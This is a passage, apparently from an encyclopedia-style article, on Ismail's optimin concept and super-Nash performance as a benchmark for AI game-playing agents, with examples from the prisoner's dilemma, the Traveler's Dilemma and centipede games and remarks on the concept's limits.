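In *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance*, Ismail (2022) proposes a corresponding benchmark for AI systems. To achieve super-Nash performance, players must get at least their Nash equilibrium payoffs, even if others switch strategies to increase their own payoffs. Two programs that always cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma earn more than in equilibrium but fail this test, because either would earn less than its equilibrium payoff against a program that defects.

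Ismail proves that for every Nash equilibrium, some optimin meets the benchmark. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can profit by changing strategy alone, so each player's worst case is the equilibrium payoff. If no agreement improves on those worst cases, the equilibrium is itself an optimin. Otherwise, some optimin improves on them.

The predictions fit several experiments in which people cooperate more than Nash equilibrium implies. In the Traveler's Dilemma, when the reward for naming the lower figure is small, a traveller can profit from undercutting $100 only by claiming $99, which leaves the other with $97. When the reward is large, undercutting hurts the other traveller much more, and the optimin falls to $2. People's claims also fall when the reward is large, although the Nash equilibrium is $2 in both cases. In a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds, two players who both use tit for tat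 get 300 each. One of them could profit by defecting in the last round, but the other would already have earned 297. A player using tit for tat never finishes more than 5 points behind, so if the opponent profits by changing strategy, that player still gets more than 295. Each player gets only 100 in the equilibrium where both always defect.

Optimin predicts cooperation in centipede games with a growing total and at least four nodes. It predicts stopping at once when the total is constant. Other theories also explain why people continue. Under iterated regret minimization, for example, players choose the strategy that limits how much they could later regret. *Iterated Regret Minimization* (2008) finds that such players stop only at the last possible round when payoffs grow exponentially. *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) applies another solution concept to a 20-turn game in which both players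 get over 500,000 if they reach the end.

*Super-Nash Performance*, the paper on optimin, appeared in the *International Economic Review* in 2025. In *New research could reshape our understanding of AI* (King's College London, 2025), Ismail calls optimin the "best" achievable solution and as large an improvement on Nash equilibrium as Nash equilibrium was on earlier ideas. He is more cautious in his 2019 paper, where he writes that no single process of reasoning is likely to capture human behaviour and that optimin adds nothing new in two-player zero-sum games. Optimin also doesn't always give a single outcome. With single actions in the U-and-D game, both U with L and D with R qualify as optimin, so the two sides could still disagree about which to play.

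The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds when the players can't see each other's choices. In the three-action game, a player who expects the other to cheat by playing B will choose C, hoping for 210, but both get nothing if the other has kept to A.

A visible commitment removes this danger. If the machine commits to A and the human sees it, the human's best response is B, which gives the machine 100 and the human 105. The machine earns twenty times its Nash payoff. But the human is 5 ahead, and would be 5 ahead again if the roles were swapped, so the machine has lost by either of Ismail's definitions of outperformance.
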